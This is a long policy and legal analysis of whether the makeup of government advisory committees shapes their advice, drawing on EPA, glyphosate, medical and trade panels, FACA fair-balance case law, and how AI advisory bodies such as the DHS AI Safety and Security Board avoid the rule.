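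The choice of members still affected the advice. If Wheeler's committee had consisted of the specialists he dismissed, it would have advised him to cut the annual limit by at least 2 micrograms, and he would have had to explain in writing why he rejected that advice. But in 2018, Cox's papers would have been a better guide to what the committee would advise than the number of industry seats.

### Glyphosate: when the question differs too

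Differences between panels' conclusions can also mislead. In March 2015, 17 experts convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard". In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found it unlikely to cause cancer through diet. Campaigners on each side blamed the other side's experts.

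The two panels answered different questions. IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. The joint panel assessed risk, meaning how likely harm is at the exposure people get from food. Glyphosate could cause cancer in farmworkers who spray it for decades and still be harmless as a trace in bread, so both conclusions could be correct.

The European authority also assessed hazard, and its disagreement with IARC had more to do with which studies each used. IARC uses only evidence that the public can examine, whereas regulators also rely on unpublished tests that manufacturers submit. The European authority judged glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals that may be toxic.

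Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the studies that IARC and the EPA used to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA. He found in 2019 that about 70% of the tests IARC relied on had found damage, against about 1% of the tests companies had submitted to the EPA. Benbrook had testified for people suing glyphosate's maker, Monsanto, but others can check his count. Two panels with identical members could have reached opposite conclusions from such different sets of studies.

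Both sides also had conflicts of interest. Christopher Portier, who advised IARC's experts without a vote, later earned money from law firms suing Monsanto. Alan Boobis, who chaired the joint panel, held a senior post at a research institute that had received money from Monsanto. In 2016, after a pesticide trade group objected, the EPA removed the epidemiologist Peter Infante from a panel that was about to review the agency's assessment of glyphosate. Because the panels differed in their questions, evidence and members, nobody can say how much of the disagreement came from the members.

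People comparing AI panels can make the same mistake. The UN's scientific panel examined whether AI agents can escape their developers' control, which is close to asking about hazard. If PCAST is asked how much risk today's models pose with their current safeguards and gives a more reassuring answer, the reason may be the different question rather than the executives on the council. To compare the panels fairly, a researcher would first have to check whether both considered the same models, and whether PCAST used companies' unpublished test results that the UN panel never saw.

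## Studies across many advisory committees

To find out how often new members change the advice, researchers need to study many committees rather than a few unusual pairs. Most who have done so counted seats, because membership lists are public. Far fewer recorded what the committees recommended. Critics often cite the seat counts as evidence of biased advice, but the counts alone can't show that the advice was biased.

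### Panels with financial conflicts

The most systematic evidence on advice comes from medicine. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of whether people with financial ties to drug or device makers recommend those companies' products more often. The studies covered 1,809 "advisory committee reports" (records of meetings), and the reviewers could pool 629 of them for their main comparison. A report counts as favorable if it records a vote to approve a drug or device.

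Committees with at least one financially conflicted member voted for the product 1.20 times as often as committees with none. This ratio, called the relative risk, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.45.

The reviewers also calculated that every 7.7 meetings with conflicted members would produce about one extra favorable verdict. Combined with the relative risk of 1.20, this implies that roughly 65% of meetings without conflicted members favored the product, compared with 78% of meetings with them. The interval around the 78% runs from 64% to 94%, so the data are compatible with conflicts making no difference and also with conflicted panels approving nearly everything. An official would be equally wrong to read the result as "no effect" because the relative risk's interval includes 1, or to read it as a proven 20% increase.

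| What the reviewers compared | Sample | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee meetings | 629 meetings, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Individual committee members | 17,816 votes, 3 studies | 1.14 | 1.07–1.21 |
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines, 4 studies | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews, 4 studies | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces, 4 studies | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
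| Meetings, guidelines, reviews and opinion pieces combined | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

People are most likely to quote the combined figure because its interval excludes 1. But the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance, and it mixes committees with editorials, where a consultant has no colleagues to object to what they write.

The intervals also account only for chance. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared might have differed in ways other than conflicts of interest. Financial ties are common in cancer medicine, for example, so a comparison of conflicted and unconflicted panels may partly compare cancer drugs with other drugs. The review also includes work by Lurie and by Pham-Kanter, so it is not independent of the FDA voting studies described earlier.

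For AI panels, the review's biggest limitation is that it mainly compared having some conflicted members with having none. Nejstgaard and colleagues also compared documents by whether at least half of the authors or members had ties, and found no difference, but they had little data. The review therefore can't show whether an industry-heavy panel gives different advice from a panel with two or three industry members. None of the studies had data on whether the chair was conflicted, which would matter for a body like the commission Eric Schmidt chaired.

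Undisclosed ties probably hide part of any effect. Eleven of the 21 studies relied only on what the documents themselves disclosed, which can be very little. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found a conflict-of-interest statement in only one of 45 guidelines, but a search found ties for 53% of the 254 authors. If many supposedly independent authors have ties, the two groups are more alike than they appear, and comparing them will tend to understate the difference.

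Rules limiting the share of conflicted members can also fail in practice. According to *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, 41 organizations said that most members of their guideline panels had to be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of them had issued a guideline for which most panelists disclosed ties to biomedical companies.

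Only one study in the review looked at professional background as well as money. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (a ratio of 2.10, with an interval from 0.92 to 4.77). Twelve guidelines are too few to be conclusive, and radiologists earn income from screening, so the difference could reflect financial interest as well as professional outlook.

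### Patients, experts and guests on a Medicare panel

A panel can also split along lines that have little to do with industry. *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests* (Lavertu, Walters and Weimer, 2012) compared votes from 2005 through 2009 on the committee that advises on which treatments to cover under Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people. Patient and consumer representatives were generally more optimistic about treatments than the members appointed for their expertise.

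The gap appeared mostly on technical questions. The two groups' assessments hardly differed on questions more directly related to Medicare benefits. The same members can therefore look divided or united depending on what officials ask them, as the EU expert group's two assignments also suggested.

The experts' votes correlated with Medicare's later coverage decisions. The agency may have followed the votes, or its staff may have read the same evidence and agreed. Guest experts seemed to have the most influence when the committee was divided. A researcher who counted only the standing members of an AI panel would miss such guests, and an official could influence a close vote by choosing whom to invite.

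### Who gets the seats in Washington

The broadest study of membership concerns party politics. In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) drew a random sample of 2,500 from the 334,248 people who served on federal advisory committees between 1997 and 2017, leaving out grant-review panels. They matched 1,081 of the sampled members to records of political donations and used a standard method to place each donor on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

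Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. A new appointee's expected score was about 0.61 points more conservative under George W. Bush than under Barack Obama, nearly the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and a former head of the Democratic National Committee. The two presidents' appointees still overlapped considerably. If appointees' scores are spread about as widely as those of donors in general, a random Bush appointee would be more conservative than a random Obama appointee about two times in three.

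More than half the people in the sample had not donated enough to get a score, and they may be less partisan than those who had. Donations also don't reliably indicate industry ties, since an oil executive and a retired general can have the same score. But the study shows that the appointer's politics predict who sits on committees across the whole government, so the replacements at the EPA were an extreme case of a common pattern.

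Congress seems to have less control over membership than its statutes suggest. Steven Balla and John Wright argued in 2001 that legislators write membership rules to keep the interests behind a law represented after it passes. Their main example, as Feinstein and Hemel describe it, was the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, whose 15 seats Congress divided equally among the general public, state and local agencies, and private organizations concerned with water. Balla and Wright found that appointments from 1995 to 1997 broadly matched the interests active in the debate over the law.

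Feinstein and Hemel doubt that such categories constrain an agency head much. One "general public" seat apparently went to the general counsel of an iron manufacturer that had faced several criminal prosecutions for environmental offenses. In their data, appointees' politics correlated with the president's but not with those of the current Congress or the Congress that created the committee. An official filling a "civil society" quota on an AI board would have similar freedom to choose.

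They also found that agency heads are more likely to convene policy committees when their career staff disagree with the administration. This complicates comparisons of committees' advice, because the committees do not cover a random sample of policy questions. Committees are more common on questions where political appointees wanted a second opinion, which may be the questions those appointees cared about most.

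### Business seats in Brussels

The European Commission consults hundreds of expert groups, including the AI group that argued over red lines. *Biased Access?* (Rasmussen and Gross, 2015) examines how interest groups are selected for them. In 2013 ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns for lobbying transparency, reported that corporate interests held just over half of the non-government seats in groups created over about a year.

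The corporate share in that count would be lower if it included all seats in these groups, because national officials hold many of them. Which figure is more useful depends on how much the officials speak up, which a membership list can't show. Selection studies and seat counts like these measure access to the Commission, not what an expert group would have recommended with different members.

### Trade committees, where seats and advice can be seen together

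American trade policy comes closer to linking the two. Congress set up a system of private-sector trade advisers in 1974. *Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees* (Simmons 2014) describes its three tiers. The top committee advises on overall trade policy, and committees in the middle tier cover subjects such as labor and the environment. The lowest tier gives technical advice by sector, and in 2014 it included 16 industry committees for products such as steel and chemicals. Members can read draft negotiating texts that the public can't see.

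Members of an industry committee generally have to represent an American business that trades internationally, or an association of such businesses. This keeps out most unions and environmental groups, although officials may appoint a few people from nongovernmental organizations. The chairs must work full-time for a company or a trade association.

A public health group, the Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health, counted 20 committee members from the drug industry and seven from the tobacco industry in 2005. The industry committees had no public health representatives, and an employee of Altria, which owns the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA, chaired the consumer goods committee. By 2009 the drug industry had 27 members, and two people from public health organizations had joined committees that dealt with medicines. Congress's auditors had found in 2002 that most nonbusiness members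 sat on a few middle-tier committees, which were less active and productive than the technical ones.

Simmons links this imbalance to the content of trade deals. The US agreement with Australia, for example, barred makers of generic drugs from relying on a brand-name company's safety and effectiveness data for five years. This clause benefited brand-name companies, but they also lobby trade officials and Congress directly, so the agreement might have included it even if professors had held every committee seat.

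In 2009, members of the environmental committee learned that industry committee members had urged the government to challenge the EU's chemical safety law at the World Trade Organization. Some environmental groups on the middle-tier committee supported the law. One of their leaders said that trade officials had at first resisted sharing the industry recommendation, which left the committee less time to respond. Industry's advantage in this dispute came from giving its advice first, so a few more environmental seats on another committee might not have helped much.

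Defenders of the industry committees argue that other interests already have seats on the upper-tier committees, and that the technical committees struggle to agree even without those interests. Negotiators need to know practical details such as which customs forms delay shipments, which is a good reason to consult exporters but a weaker reason to give them nearly all the seats on a committee that also discusses tobacco or drug patents. Critics have challenged the committees' membership in court.

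The system's best feature for researchers is that each committee must report on any agreement that affects its interests. After negotiators finished the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 12-country trade agreement, in 2015, the labor committee opposed it and most industry committees supported it. Advice plainly varied with membership here, but these members were appointed to speak for unions and companies, so the contrast is weak evidence about panels whose members are supposed to give their own judgment.

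### Why so few studies connect members to advice

Secrecy is the most basic obstacle to studying advisory committees. SEJ's *Federal Advisory Committee Meetings All Too Often Closed to Public* (2015) reports that federal committees closed more than two-thirds of their meetings. For *The Role of Advisory Committees in Bureaucratic Oversight*, Miller, Curry and Kennedy (2021) had to use a freedom-of-information request to study a committee of federal prosecutors that advises the attorney general, and they focused on its composition because that was easy to observe. Every member came from a known pool, the serving US attorneys, so they could compare the people chosen with everyone who was eligible. Researchers studying AI committees lack this advantage because nobody has a list of eligible AI experts.

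Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, treated closed meetings as a possible sign of improper influence and examined how they correlated with interest-group membership and with who had authorized the committee. Committees created jointly by Congress and an agency looked most vulnerable to such influence, especially some at the agriculture and commerce departments. Karty warned that the pattern might be specific to the previous six years, when the number of closed meetings had tripled. Closed meetings are also ambiguous evidence because the law lets the industry trade committees, which the Commerce Department helps run, meet in private to protect negotiating positions.

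An earlier thesis, *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (Karty, 2001), used survey data to study how well committees worked. Balanced membership strongly improved their effectiveness, while openness reduced it somewhat. Karty's explanation was that balance makes advice more credible, so officials are less likely to dismiss it as cheap talk. Even an official with no interest in fairness might accept this argument for balance. But a committee can be effective, in the sense that officials listen to it, without giving better advice.

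Reports are also much harder to code than votes. A drug panel answers yes or no, whereas an AI panel may make 50 recommendations, some hedged with "consider" or "explore". Two careful readers can disagree about whether "developers should support independent assessments" is strict. Committees' tasks also differ widely. A study that pooled a panel on tanker safety with one on arts funding would need a common scale of strictness, and it is hard to imagine a good one.

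*The Federal Advisory Committee System* (Gage, 1977) describes a Coast Guard committee made up entirely of people from the oil industry, the shipping industry and the federal government. The committee recommended against requiring double bottoms on large oil tankers, and the Coast Guard put its recommendations almost unchanged into a proposed rule. The advice matched the members' interests, but no committee with different members considered the same question, so we can't tell from this case what other advisers would have said about the cost.

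Options that a committee never raises are even harder to study, because its report contains nothing about them to code. A researcher could list the options proposed to the committee in public comments, then check which ones the report discusses, including any it rejects. If industry-heavy panels failed to discuss licensing more often than other panels that had received the same proposals, that would be evidence of industry influence over the agenda.

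The public FACA database holds members' names, occupations and committee assignments, and language models can now read far more reports than a team of research assistants could. But according to Feinstein and Hemel, 1,019 committees held 7,885 meetings in fiscal year 2017 and issued only 630 reports, so much of the advice must have been in minutes, letters and conversation. The trade committees' reports would be a good place to start, because many committees with different members have to assess the same agreement.

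## The fair-balance rule in US law and in the courts

In 1972, long before researchers had much evidence on whether an advisory committee's makeup matters, Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires balanced membership. But the law never defines balance, and people who sue over a lopsided committee often lose before a judge evaluates its membership.

### What Congress wrote

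FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in two respects: the viewpoints its members bring and the work the committee has to do. Another provision calls for safeguards so that advice reflects the committee's independent judgment and is not "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". Congress wrote both provisions as requirements for future laws that create committees, and told presidents and agency heads to follow them too, as far as they apply.

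The two halves of the fair-balance rule can conflict. On a committee about testing frontier models, balancing points of view might require a consumer advocate and a civil liberties lawyer as well as engineers, while the committee's function might require ten people who have run such tests, most of whom work for developers. FACA doesn't rank one half above the other or limit any group's share of the seats.

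Lawmakers were clearly concerned about industry influence. Kayatta (2020) recounts in the appeals court opinion *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* that the White House budget office had worked closely with an advisory council made up entirely of business officials, with no seats for consumers, labor or small business. A House report on the bill described another unbalanced committee, which was preparing a questionnaire on industrial waste. Most of its members came from industry, and none came from conservation, clean-water or consumer groups. Both committees left some groups out completely, so the examples give little guidance on whether a panel with nine executives and one environmentalist would be fairly balanced.

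### From charter to appointment

Agencies apply the rule mostly through documents. A committee's charter states its function, which helps determine what counts as balance. The membership balance plan described the points of view the committee needed. GSA kept the plan when it revised its rule in 2024 but dropped it in December 2025. Balance may now be harder to enforce, because judges have been more willing to review it when a document spells out what a particular committee needs.

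Agencies can also weaken the system through the legal category they give a member. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had appointed people as representative members, and so hadn't reviewed them for conflicts of interest, even though the agencies wanted those people's own expert advice. Fair balance matters most on such a committee, because if nobody checks an executive's shareholdings, the main protection against the executive's bias is a colleague with a different interest.

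### Who is allowed to sue

FACA doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency decisions. They need standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The dispute must also be justiciable, meaning the law supplies a standard judges can apply.

An early challenge to an advisory panel's membership failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Senator Lee Metcalf and a private citizen, Robert Brown, sued over the National Petroleum Council, whose members all represented the petroleum industry. Brown argued that its advice would lead to higher fuel prices, less interest in alternative energy and more pollution. In *Metcalf v. National Petroleum Council* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the dismissal.

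Hogan (1992) explains in *Public Citizen v. DHHS* that Brown's injury depended on a chain of events: the council's membership would have to bias its advice, agencies would have to adopt policies favoring oil companies, and those policies would have to harm consumers. The court called this "speculative and conjectural in the purest sense". Metcalf, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on fuels, said that biased advice made the subcommittee's work worse, but the judges found no concrete injury to him either. They also feared having to supervise the membership of advisory committees continually.

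The studies of drug panels and air-quality committees would help a plaintiff today with the first step in Brown's chain, but they wouldn't prove that one committee's membership had raised the price of fuel.

Six years later, recipients of federal food aid used a different legal argument to challenge a committee of up to 150 people that Ronald Reagan had set up to find savings in government. Nearly all its members were executives of large corporations, with one person from labor and two academics. The challengers objected that it had no public interest advocates or food aid recipients.

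In *Nat. Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, Gesell (1983) let the challengers sue. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit called standing a close question that it did not need to settle, but leaned toward the same answer. It said in a footnote that people with a direct interest in a committee's purpose are injured when officials ignore the balance requirement. Under this theory, the injury is exclusion from the committee, so the challengers don't have to show that its advice led to a cut in their benefits.

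The challengers still lost at first. Judge Gesell reasoned that even 150 members could not represent every view on federal spending, and that Reagan wanted only the expertise of people who had managed large organizations. He found that the executives suited that purpose, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

But before the appeal was decided, the committee recommended repealing three food stamp benefits. The challengers took this new evidence back to Gesell, who ruled that the recommendations went beyond cost control into national policy, on which the committee needed members who represented the people affected. A committee of corporate executives was therefore balanced for advice on management but not for advice on who should receive food stamps. Gesell declared that the committee had violated FACA in developing and approving the recommendations, and the government did not appeal.

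Other courts have looked at a committee's function. In 1988 a district judge decided that Reagan's privatization commission did not have to include a critic of privatization, because its main job was to identify activities suitable for the private sector. By the same reasoning, officials who ask a panel how to speed up AI adoption might not have to appoint anyone who thinks adoption is already too fast.

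Timing is also a problem for challengers, because their injury may be only speculative if they sue before a committee reports, and the court may be unable to undo the advice if they sue afterward. In a 1981 case, an organization of ophthalmologists objected to a panel that it said favored optometrists. The panel had helped prepare a report recommending wider Medicare payments for optometrists' services. The courts found that withdrawing the report wouldn't help, because Congress could extend the payments anyway. Congress did so before the appeals court ruled.

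### Three judges on one food-safety committee

The D.C. Circuit could have settled the law in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989). The committee advised the government on which germs in food were most dangerous and how to control them. Of its 19 members, six worked for food companies, one for a food processors' organization, two for food research firms and six for federal agencies. The other four were two professors and two state officials. Consumer groups complained that none of the members represented consumers.

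The three appeals judges each wrote separately:

| | Daniel Friedman | Laurence Silberman | Harry Edwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the consumer groups sue? | Did not say | No. A court would have to make policy to remedy the injury | Yes. Appointing someone to represent consumers would remedy it |
| Could judges apply the rule? | Did not discuss it, but reviewed the appointments deferentially | No. Choosing which views deserve a seat is political | Yes. Congress meant to limit officials' discretion |
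| What was the committee's job? | Mainly technical and scientific | Did not need to decide | Making policy choices that affect consumers' health |
| Was it balanced? | Yes | Did not need to decide | No |
| Result | Dismiss the suit | Dismiss the suit | Return it to the lower court |

Silberman objected that the relevant points of view are "virtually infinite". A court would have to decide which of them deserved seats and then whether any current member represented them. He compared the task to a congressional chair choosing witnesses for a hearing. Consumers disagree, for instance, over whether safer food is worth a higher price, so a judge who ordered a "consumer seat" would also have to decide what kind of consumer should fill it.

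Edwards, in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, thought the problem was much smaller. The consumer groups wanted at least one member with a consumer background; they weren't asking for every consumer viewpoint or for somebody who shared their precise opinions. He argued that Congress expected courts to infer members' viewpoints from their employment and background, so judges wouldn't need to examine their personal opinions.

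Edwards's method gives a court something it can check, but the court can still misjudge the members. The trial judge in the same case had objected to treating a job in the food industry as proof of opposition to regulation. The survey evidence on AI partly supports that objection, since company and university experts differ a good deal on trust in companies but much less on whether AI will benefit the country. But a court that relied on members' stated opinions would have to question every appointee, and candidates would soon learn which answers to give.

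The consumer groups lost the case but may have gained what they wanted, because the Agriculture Department appointed Frank Calia, one of Public Citizen's nominees, to the committee while the case was pending.

Because the judges disagreed, lower courts had no clear rule to follow. In 1992 Judge Hogan called the case law "a legal quagmire" when he dismissed a challenge to a committee on reforming the FDA. The committee had recommended that federal rules override conflicting state rules, and a California agency and several advocacy groups complained that the states had no representative on the committee. Hogan found no standard for deciding who could speak for all 50 states. He also thought withdrawing the recommendation would achieve nothing, because people in government had already read it.

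### Trade committees and land councils

Courts outside Washington have also disagreed. Public health groups sued over six of the industry trade committees described earlier because none had a member from the public health community. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that it had no meaningful standard to apply. The Trade Act says these committees should represent industry, labor, agricultural or service interests "insofar as is practicable", and the judges said they couldn't tell when adding a public health member would be practicable or would produce the right balance.

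A federal judge in Seattle had been more willing to intervene in 1999, ordering officials to put environmental representatives on trade committees for wood and paper products. Both suits sought much the same remedy, a seat for a group that had none. The Seattle ruling suggests that a judge can decide whether a group is missing without working out the ideal share for every other group.

The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the trade committees. It distinguished a 2004 Tenth Circuit decision about councils that advise on public land, because federal regulations described who should sit on those councils and so gave the Tenth Circuit a standard to enforce. The Fifth Circuit had allowed review in 1999 without such detailed membership rules, mainly because most earlier decisions favored review.

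### The First Circuit and the EPA's grant directive

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, took the broader view in 2020. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard and the Union of Concerned Scientists had challenged Scott Pruitt's directive barring scientists with EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. They argued that the directive favored industry because grant holders mostly worked at universities and nonprofits. They also alleged that the number of industry-affiliated scientists on the EPA's Science Advisory Board had tripled.

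The trial judge, Saylor, dismissed the suit in 2019. Saylor found that Sheppard had standing because of the grant she had given up, but saw no objective point at which a committee becomes balanced. Saylor adopted the reasoning of a judge in Washington who had dismissed a parallel suit. That judge had asked what percentage of issues two people must agree on before one can represent the other. The judge had also noted that administrators naturally pick people who share their policy preferences, so it is unclear when that influence becomes "inappropriate".

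The court reversed the dismissal in an opinion by Kayatta. The judges accepted that officials have wide discretion but concluded that courts can enforce its outer limits. If the EPA announced that only people paid by a regulated business could serve, the judges would expect FACA to let them review the policy. Otherwise the law would have failed to end one of the arrangements that led Congress to pass it. They cited a 2019 Supreme Court case in which the justices reviewed a census question, even though the law let the commerce secretary decide the form and content of the census.

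The First Circuit also read FACA as requiring an agency that restricts who may serve to consider whether the restriction would increase the influence of special interests. The agency must avoid the restriction if it would increase that influence inappropriately. Courts can enforce this duty more easily than they can enforce an ideal mix of members, because a judge can check whether the agency's explanation addressed the problem. But an official can comply by writing a better memorandum, even if the membership hardly changes.

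The First Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the EPA had broken the law. By then, a New York court had ruled against the directive in another suit because the EPA hadn't justified the change. The agency abandoned the directive later in 2020.

Industry-affiliated scientists have used the fair-balance rule too. After Michael Regan replaced the clean-air committee in 2021, the statistician Stanley Young and Tony Cox, the committee's former chair, sued. They argued that the new committee was unbalanced because it lacked scientists affiliated with industry. This resembles Edwards's reasoning about consumers, because if employment indicates a point of view, a committee without anyone from industry is missing that point of view. A federal judge in Washington refused in February 2022 to halt the committee's work, and it sent its advice on fine particles the next month.

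*The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a law review note, proposes that courts stop comparing members and instead examine whether the committee's record discusses all the relevant viewpoints. This test could reveal that a panel never considered an option such as licensing, an effect of membership that voting studies miss. But judges would still have to decide which viewpoints are relevant, and a committee could pass the test by describing an opposing view and dismissing it in a paragraph.

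### The climate group: a violation without a test of balance

The Energy Department's Climate Working Group seemed easy to challenge under the fair-balance rule because its five members all had similar views. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in 2025, alleging that the group had worked in secret.

The government first argued that FACA didn't apply because the five researchers had only provided information. The department also dissolved the group. In September 2025 the court ruled that the group was an advisory committee but denied a preliminary injunction because it found no irreparable injury, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025).

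The government then argued that the case was moot because the group no longer existed. *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* reports that the judge, William Young, observed that the government's lawyers had ignored the alleged violations. On January 30, 2026, he entered a judgment against the department. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* quotes him as saying that the violations were "established as a matter of law". He found that the group had given policy advice and not merely exchanged facts.

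According to the Climate Litigation Database, Young was satisfied that the government had remedied the injury, a lack of information, by releasing records. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated FACA.

The judgment is weak guidance on how balanced a panel must be, because the government hadn't defended the group's membership and Young didn't have to decide how many mainstream climate scientists it should have included. A department can still get the advice it wants by using a like-minded panel, publishing the report and dissolving the panel, even if it later hands over the panel's records.

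### The vaccine committee: balance as expertise

Judge Brian Murphy's ruling on the federal vaccine committee went much further. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups had sued in July 2025, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 committee members. On March 16, 2026, Murphy issued a preliminary ruling that the groups were likely to win their claim that the new committee violated the fair-balance rule.

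Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) explains that Murphy found the groups had standing partly because the government had removed their representatives from the committee's working groups. This reasoning resembles the exclusion theory from the food-aid case. Murphy also identified practical injuries to doctors, including billing changes, unused vaccine doses and unpaid counseling.

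To assess the committee's balance, Murphy examined each new member's qualifications and found that about six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. This judgment concerns whether the committee could perform its function and doesn't depend on members' ties to vaccine makers or on how many supported or opposed vaccination. Murphy also criticized Kennedy for choosing the members without the rigorous screening that the department had used for decades. The committee's own paperwork, including a charter that Kennedy had signed and a balance plan from January 2024, described a nonpartisan, scientific body.

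Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, which left too few members for the committee to meet. He also suspended votes taken at three meetings and adopted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), along with a January 2026 memo that changed the childhood vaccine schedule. The ruling therefore changed both the committee's membership and the advice in force.

In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue for the government that the committee's makeup injures nobody, because a recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC's director adopts it. To show that FACA applied to the committee, the challengers had themselves told Murphy that it was still primarily advisory. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, so the older vaccine schedule stays in place however the appeal ends.

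The lawyers also say that an appointment isn't a final agency action of the kind courts can review. They distinguish the EPA case because Pruitt had issued a written directive that excluded a whole class of scientists, while Kennedy issued no such policy and appointed people over several months. If the First Circuit accepts this distinction, an official could avoid review by excluding a class of scientists through individual appointments instead of a written directive.

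Their objection to the remedy is harder to answer. Murphy suspended members he had not found unqualified, reasoning that the appointment process had "tainted" the whole committee. The government had argued that he should suspend only as many appointments as it took to cure the imbalance. Suppose balance meant that at least half the members needed vaccine experience. Suspending three of the inexperienced members would have been enough:

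$$\frac{6}{15-3}=\frac{1}{2}$$

But neither FACA nor the government's lawyers supplied such a threshold. Without one, Murphy couldn't have calculated how many members to suspend. Letting Kennedy's department correct the balance would have left the choice with the officials whose selection process Murphy had criticized.

The First Circuit heard the appeal on October 6, 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Matthew Zorn told the judges Murphy's order was keeping the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that the judges also had trouble with the order's legal basis, and that one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on. Tough questions at a hearing don't reliably predict a ruling, and the court does not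 appear to have decided the case by early December.

### Would an industry-heavy panel of qualified people fail?

Different judges have treated balance as a matter of viewpoints, interests or expertise, and an industry-heavy panel would fare differently under each. If balance means viewpoints, a challenger would have to show which opinions the panel lacks, and Silberman thought courts could not conduct that inquiry. Executives on the panel can also point to their own disagreements. Chipmakers and model developers, for example, may take opposite sides on export controls.

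A test based on expertise would probably help a panel of technology executives. Kennedy's appointees had little vaccine experience, but people who run AI companies can usually show long experience with the technology. A challenger could still argue that the panel's function requires other knowledge. Nine chip and software executives might be well qualified to discuss data center security but not to assess engineered pathogens.

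An imbalance of interests is the most promising basis for a challenge, especially if the panel advises on legal duties for its members' own companies. Edwards would have required someone to represent consumers on a committee that recommended food-safety rules, and Gesell required representation for food stamp recipients once the executives advised on benefits. A panel made up only of AI executives and investors that recommended against licensing would be vulnerable on the same reasoning. But both judges focused on groups with no representation, so an official could probably meet their objection by appointing one or two credible public members and leaving industry with most of the seats.

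That fix might change the advice very little if the panel votes by majority, though a public member could still put licensing on the agenda or publish a dissent.

The charter's wording may protect an official from a legal challenge better than appointing a public member would. If the charter asks industry leaders how to build data centers faster, a court will probably accept a panel of industry leaders. The official's legal risk rises if that panel also advises on whether AI companies should be liable for the harm their models cause. Reagan's panel of executives ran into this problem when it moved from office management to food stamps.

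## Which AI bodies the fair-balance rule reaches

The fair-balance rule applies only to bodies that FACA covers. To be covered, a committee must have an outside member, and the president or an agency must have "established or utilized" it to get advice. An official who wants advice from a lopsided group can therefore avoid the rule by using a group that fails to meet any one part of this definition. AI policymakers have avoided the rule in several of these ways.

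### Ways to fall outside the law

The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary of homeland security exempt an advisory committee from FACA by publishing a notice. Alejandro Mayorkas exempted the AI Safety and Security Board because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). All the outside members were to serve as representatives, and none could be special government employees, so the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia didn't have to file financial disclosures.

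The department promised "a balanced membership" in the same notice, but nobody could have sued under FACA if it had broken that promise. There is good reason to discuss in private how AI could help someone attack a power grid, and FACA already lets agencies close meetings that would reveal classified information or trade secrets. The exemption also removed the balance rule, which has little to do with secrecy.

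The director of national intelligence has a similar power and can exempt committees that the director's office sets up or uses if national security prevents them from complying. Jay Clayton holds that job and also chairs the White House AI task force. He does not appear to have used the power for the task force, which reports to Donald Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

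The fair-balance rule probably doesn't reach Clayton's task force, because FACA excludes committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. The task force's four leaders are all federal officials, and so are the vice president and treasury secretary, whom *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists as further members. The name "task force" makes no legal difference. *White House forms team to develop blueprint for national AI infrastructure* (OODA Loop, 2021) reported that the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which planned shared computing for researchers, had members from Google and Stanford and served as a federal advisory committee.

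FACA doesn't cover Congress either, so Senator Chuck Schumer could invite whoever he liked to his nine closed forums on AI. Those he invited to the first, in September 2023, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman.

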